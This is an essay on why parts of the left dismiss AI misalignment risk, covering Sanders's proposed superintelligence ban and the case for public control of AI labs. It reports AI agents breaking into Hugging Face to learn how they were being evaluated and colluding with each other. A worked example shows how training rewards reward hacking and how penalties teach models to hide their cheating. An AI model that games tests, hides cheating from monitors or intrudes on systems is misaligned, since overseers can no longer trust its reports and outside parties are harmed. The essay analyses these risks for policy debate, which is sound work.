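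Much of this scepticism comes from linguistics. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They warned that people would mistake fluency for thought, and that ever larger models would use more energy and repeat the prejudices in their training data. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, which gave critics of the industry another reason to trust its argument.

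Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had set out the underlying argument a year earlier in a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning.

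Dan Kagan-Kans points out in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026) that "in principle" means no improvement in the models could refute this. It is a claim about what meaning is. But the octopus story also suggests a testable prediction, that a system trained on sequences of symbols will not learn about what the symbols refer to. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the model. When they changed a piece in that representation, the model chose moves that were legal in the changed position.

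Misalignment doesn't require understanding in Bender's sense. A chess program can beat you without understanding what a king is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did the same damage whether or not they understood what a server was.

Many people who repeat the parrot argument use it to claim that models cannot do much. Kagan-Kans collects examples. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and The Nation compared its knowledge to a calculator's. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that the technology's improvement would stall, a few weeks before three companies released much better models. Evidence from 2026 contradicts this version of the argument. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give his hardest problems to Claude. When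 he does, it usually solves them within minutes.

### Marketing and distraction

Other critics focus on why companies talk about extinction. An executive who says a product might end the world is also telling investors that it is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat talk of extinction as part of the sales pitch. The British socialist Richard Seymour, whom Jacobin quotes, called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a long-running public relations game. The technology journalist Brian Merchant accuses the industry of "doom marketing" in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026).

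The suspicion is reasonable, since many of the same investors had recently promoted cryptocurrencies and the metaverse. But having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. A company may exaggerate a drug's strength to sell it, and the drug may still be dangerous.

The warning is also much older than the AI companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people build a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Wiener had no product to sell, and in 1949 he had written to Walter Reuther, leader of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment and to offer his help.

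Marketing is a better explanation for executives' warnings than for their employees' behavior. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant acknowledges that several researchers still working at Anthropic and OpenAI then said they were worried too. They could be wrong, and people who spend their careers on a danger may overestimate it, but that would be an honest mistake rather than a sales technique.

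Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kagan-Kans that outsiders find the executives hard to believe because people who build a product they say might destroy the world must either be psychopaths or not really think it might. Marxists have a better explanation available, which is competition. Krist WM argues in *The Gamble*, an essay for the British anti-capitalist group Plan C, that competition forces companies to keep building even what their executives fear. A writer who accepts Marx's account of competition therefore need not assume that the executives are lying.

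Bender and Hanna also think that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, they argued that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, and software used to cheat workers of their wages, not the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

Warnings about AI catastrophe do not seem to distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time, so talk of extinction may still leave committees less time for other subjects.

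Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they link to the history of eugenics. They argue that the same circle of people promises paradise and warns of apocalypse, and that both stories help AI developers avoid responsibility for the harm they do now.

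Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument, which has held up much better than the claim that models are incapable. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a defined use. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly. This objection applies to general AI under any owner, and Gebru and Torres recommend building narrow tools instead.

### The company as the monster

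The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the AI that people fear is modeled on a company. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology start-ups pursue a goal just as single-mindedly, whatever the damage. In his view, executives imagine superintelligence as a ruthless company because ruthless companies are what they know. He added that corporations, like the strawberry AI, lack insight, meaning the ability to question their own goals.

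His remark that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism, which Schneier on Security dates to 2021, makes the same point more generally. It is a claim about the people who are afraid. It explains why the strawberry story appeals to them, just as Blix and Glimmer explain the appeal of the similar story about paperclips, but it doesn't show whether such a machine could exist.

Chiang's comparison may be a reason to worry more about misalignment. If companies pursue profit against the wishes of most people, including many of their own staff, then a powerful system can have a harmful goal that nobody inside it chose. A superintelligence would also be harder to restrain than a company, because companies work at human speed, depend on employees who can refuse orders, and own property that a court can seize.

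### The quarrel on the left

Kagan-Kans compares the left's position to the right's old attitude to climate change. Sceptics used to say that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, as if a small share could not have a large effect. He argues that saying a model "just" predicts the next word is a similar mistake, because a simple operation repeated trillions of times in training can produce something complicated. He also finds it contradictory to say both that AI is a fraud and that bosses will use it to replace everyone. He thinks the belief that AI is fake encourages people to wait for the bubble to burst instead of preparing for what AI can do.

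Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that the public already agrees with the left. More Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, local coalitions have blocked data centres, and people cheered the actors and writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. The midterm elections later supported Merchant's argument, as voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

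Kagan-Kans says left-wing intellectuals describe the technology wrongly, and Merchant says left-wing campaigns are popular. These claims are partly about different things, and both can be true. A town can refuse a data centre over electricity bills, and the company can still train the same model somewhere else.

In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant accepts that AI can write decent code. But he says the important question about automation has always been what managers can do with the technology, not how powerful it is. His example is the wide stocking frame of the early 1800s, which made flat pieces of cloth that less skilled workers could stitch into stockings. These soon fell apart at the seam, but they were cheap enough to threaten the livelihoods of skilled knitters.

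This is a good argument about wages, because people can still lose their jobs to a poor machine. It doesn't apply to misalignment, which becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. Merchant wrote in a September essay that AI systems hacked other companies because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". People did train the agents and set them a hacking test, so OpenAI was responsible for what happened. But nobody directed them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. An account in which machines only do what people direct them to do doesn't explain why the agents attacked the company anyway, which is the part of the incident that most needs explaining.

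Other writers on the left have also lost patience with debunking AI hype. Hagen Blix argues in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that ending the hype would solve hardly any of the problems, because they come from the political projects that AI serves. Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, found Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She argues in *The Critics are Right* that it hardly matters politically whether human-level AI is close, and that a movement that has called the technology unimportant can't then convincingly tell people how it might change their lives.

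The left-wing blogger who wants a national laboratory complained in August 2026 that the organized left had said nothing about the Hugging Face break-in. The blogger blames the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper. It combined a prediction that larger models would not learn how the world works with sound warnings about energy and prejudice, and readers came to think they had to accept or reject it all. The blogger thinks misalignment probably comes from the arms race between companies and not from the technology itself, but admits that a democratically governed AI could still be misaligned for technical reasons, which would be "quite bad".

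### Socialists who take the danger seriously

Jacobin has published several of the sceptics, but it also published one of the first long socialist arguments for taking the risk seriously, Garrison Lovely's cover story for its winter 2024 issue. Lovely cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He argued that socialists who ignored systems that might pose this risk were giving up their say in how to govern them. He thought the deeper conflict was between people trying to make AI profitable and people trying to make it humane.

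Lovely develops this in *Obsolete* (2026), a book about the industry's attempt to replace human labour. According to Jacobin's review, he divides the debate into worriers, critics and accelerationists, and proposes a fourth group, reformers, who believe that competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both today's harms and future catastrophes. This is convincing when a company rushes out a chatbot that harms teenagers, but less so when a model learns something its developers tried to prevent.

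Bernie Sanders has done more than anyone else to bring this fear into left-wing politics. In spring 2026 he brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol, and Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) shows how much he relies on the warnings of researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That August he wrote to three chief executives asking them to pause, and said the Senate would act if they did not. The difficulty, Stanciuc notes, is that employees of the same companies had just argued that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

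On 3 September Sanders proposed a law that would bind all of them. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other during the July incident, including "We should obey collective." He called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

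He and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill three weeks later. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the pause would last until the department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need its approval before deployment. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and offending companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but it had little chance in a Republican Congress.

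The bill's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first test, and companies would reply that "broad" means nearly everything people do. Congress would have to settle what "broad" means before anyone could know which models were legal.

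The ban would apply to any "person or entity", and the summary makes no exception for a public laboratory. Sanders, the country's most famous democratic socialist, has therefore proposed to deal with misalignment through prohibition and licensing, which would work the same way whoever owned the companies. The ban also conflicts with his proposed $7 trillion public fund. It would reduce the fund's value, because investors probably value AI companies partly in the hope that they will build the kind of system he wants to ban.

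Krist WM takes the extinction warning seriously but trusts neither markets nor states, and puts more faith in mutual aid networks. These networks could help people through unemployment or a long power cut, but they could not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model.

### Why a model would cheat for any owner

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100 programming tasks and gives it a point for each program that passes an automatic test. The model can solve 90 of the tasks honestly. The other 10 contain mistakes that make them impossible to solve, so the model can pass only by tampering with the test. A model that always works honestly scores 90, and one that cheats when it is stuck scores 100. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores higher, so it will tend to produce cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

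The laboratory could hire inspectors to look for cheating. For each case they find, the model loses the point it earned plus another. Suppose they can detect six of the ten possible cheats, and the other four leave no trace.

| What the model does | Score without inspectors | Score with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Always works honestly | 90 | 90 |
| Cheats whenever it is stuck | 100 | 88 |
| Cheats only where inspectors cannot tell | 94 | 94 |

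The inspectors make open cheating a losing strategy (90 + 4 − 6 = 88), but careful cheating now scores highest. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. The laboratory could instead reward the model for reporting that it is stuck, but if such a report earns as much as a solution, the model has no incentive to attempt anything difficult.

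None of these scores depends on who owns the laboratory. A ministry or cooperative that used the same tasks and test would reward the same behaviour, so this fear about AI is not a fear about capitalism, even if most others are.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved similarly. Sanders writes that OpenAI had given them tasks that were extremely difficult, if not impossible, and that they broke in to find out how OpenAI was evaluating them. Public ownership of OpenAI would not have made those tasks easier to solve honestly.

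### What a public owner could do about it

An essay on Schneier on Security separates AI's technological problems, such as models that mix up facts or fall for simple tricks, from problems of incentives under capitalism, such as who pays for the energy. Its example is an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The software is the same in both cases, so the result depends on incentives.

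Reward hacking is a technological problem by this test, but the decision to release a model that does it is often commercial. Technological and commercial problems also affect each other. According to the essay, models got better at using the web and email because companies made that a priority, but companies have not done the same for reducing flattery. A different owner could have different priorities.

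The best reply that supporters of public control can make is that a public owner would have more time to find out how to align AI, even if it didn't know how at the start. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 training tasks and a person needs an hour to check each one for mistakes. That is 50 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, or three months for 200 people. A company that loses $100 million for each month of delay would give up $300 million. A public laboratory that sells nothing would have to pay only the checkers. They would probably miss some of the impossible tasks, but the model would have fewer chances to be rewarded for cheating.

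Public control could also bring openness. A public laboratory could be required to publish every case of cheating or hacking by its models, so that outside researchers could look for a remedy. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone else's model do the same, so the requirement would need exceptions, and governments tend to stretch such exceptions.

Finally, a public laboratory could stop if researchers never found a reliable way to align superintelligence. It could close the project and give its staff other work, whereas a company would still have investors waiting for a return. This is probably the most valuable of the three advantages, but it depends on the government wanting to stop. The Manhattan Project had no investors, yet it continued after Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb.

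The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Sanders's call for a pause by asking, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel argues that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely. His question also applies to a public laboratory. Extra time helps only if people use it for research on alignment and monitoring, and a government would have to fund that research and base its next steps on the results.

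Schneier on Security opposes pausing research, arguing that a pause treats the technology as the problem and ignores the social system around it. But the essay's own distinction between technological and social problems implies that an unsolved technological problem needs a technological solution, and a pause could give researchers time to find one. Taxing profits and enforcing antitrust law, as the essay recommends, would not show researchers how to stop a model from hiding its cheating.

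### What the dismissal costs

Socialists who dismiss misalignment give up one of the stronger reasons for opposing commercial control of AI. If AI is mostly hype, the main danger is a financial crash. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* makes this argument about jobs. Bank regulators and better unemployment insurance could deal with much of the damage, and safety would not require nationalizing AI laboratories. The case for non-commercial control is much stronger if AI could do enormous harm, because society then has more reason to forgo profits for the sake of caution.

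Dismissal also leaves others to decide what counts as superintelligence, which tests a model must pass and who may see the results. If left-wing experts stay away because they think the subject is a marketing trick, people from the companies will make most of those decisions. The public is less dismissive than many left-wing intellectuals. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

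Dismissing misalignment would do the most harm if the left won power. A socialist government that took over OpenAI would have to decide how much to spend on finding out whether its models were hiding something. Ministers who had spent years calling that question a con would be likely to cut the work, even without commercial pressure to do so.
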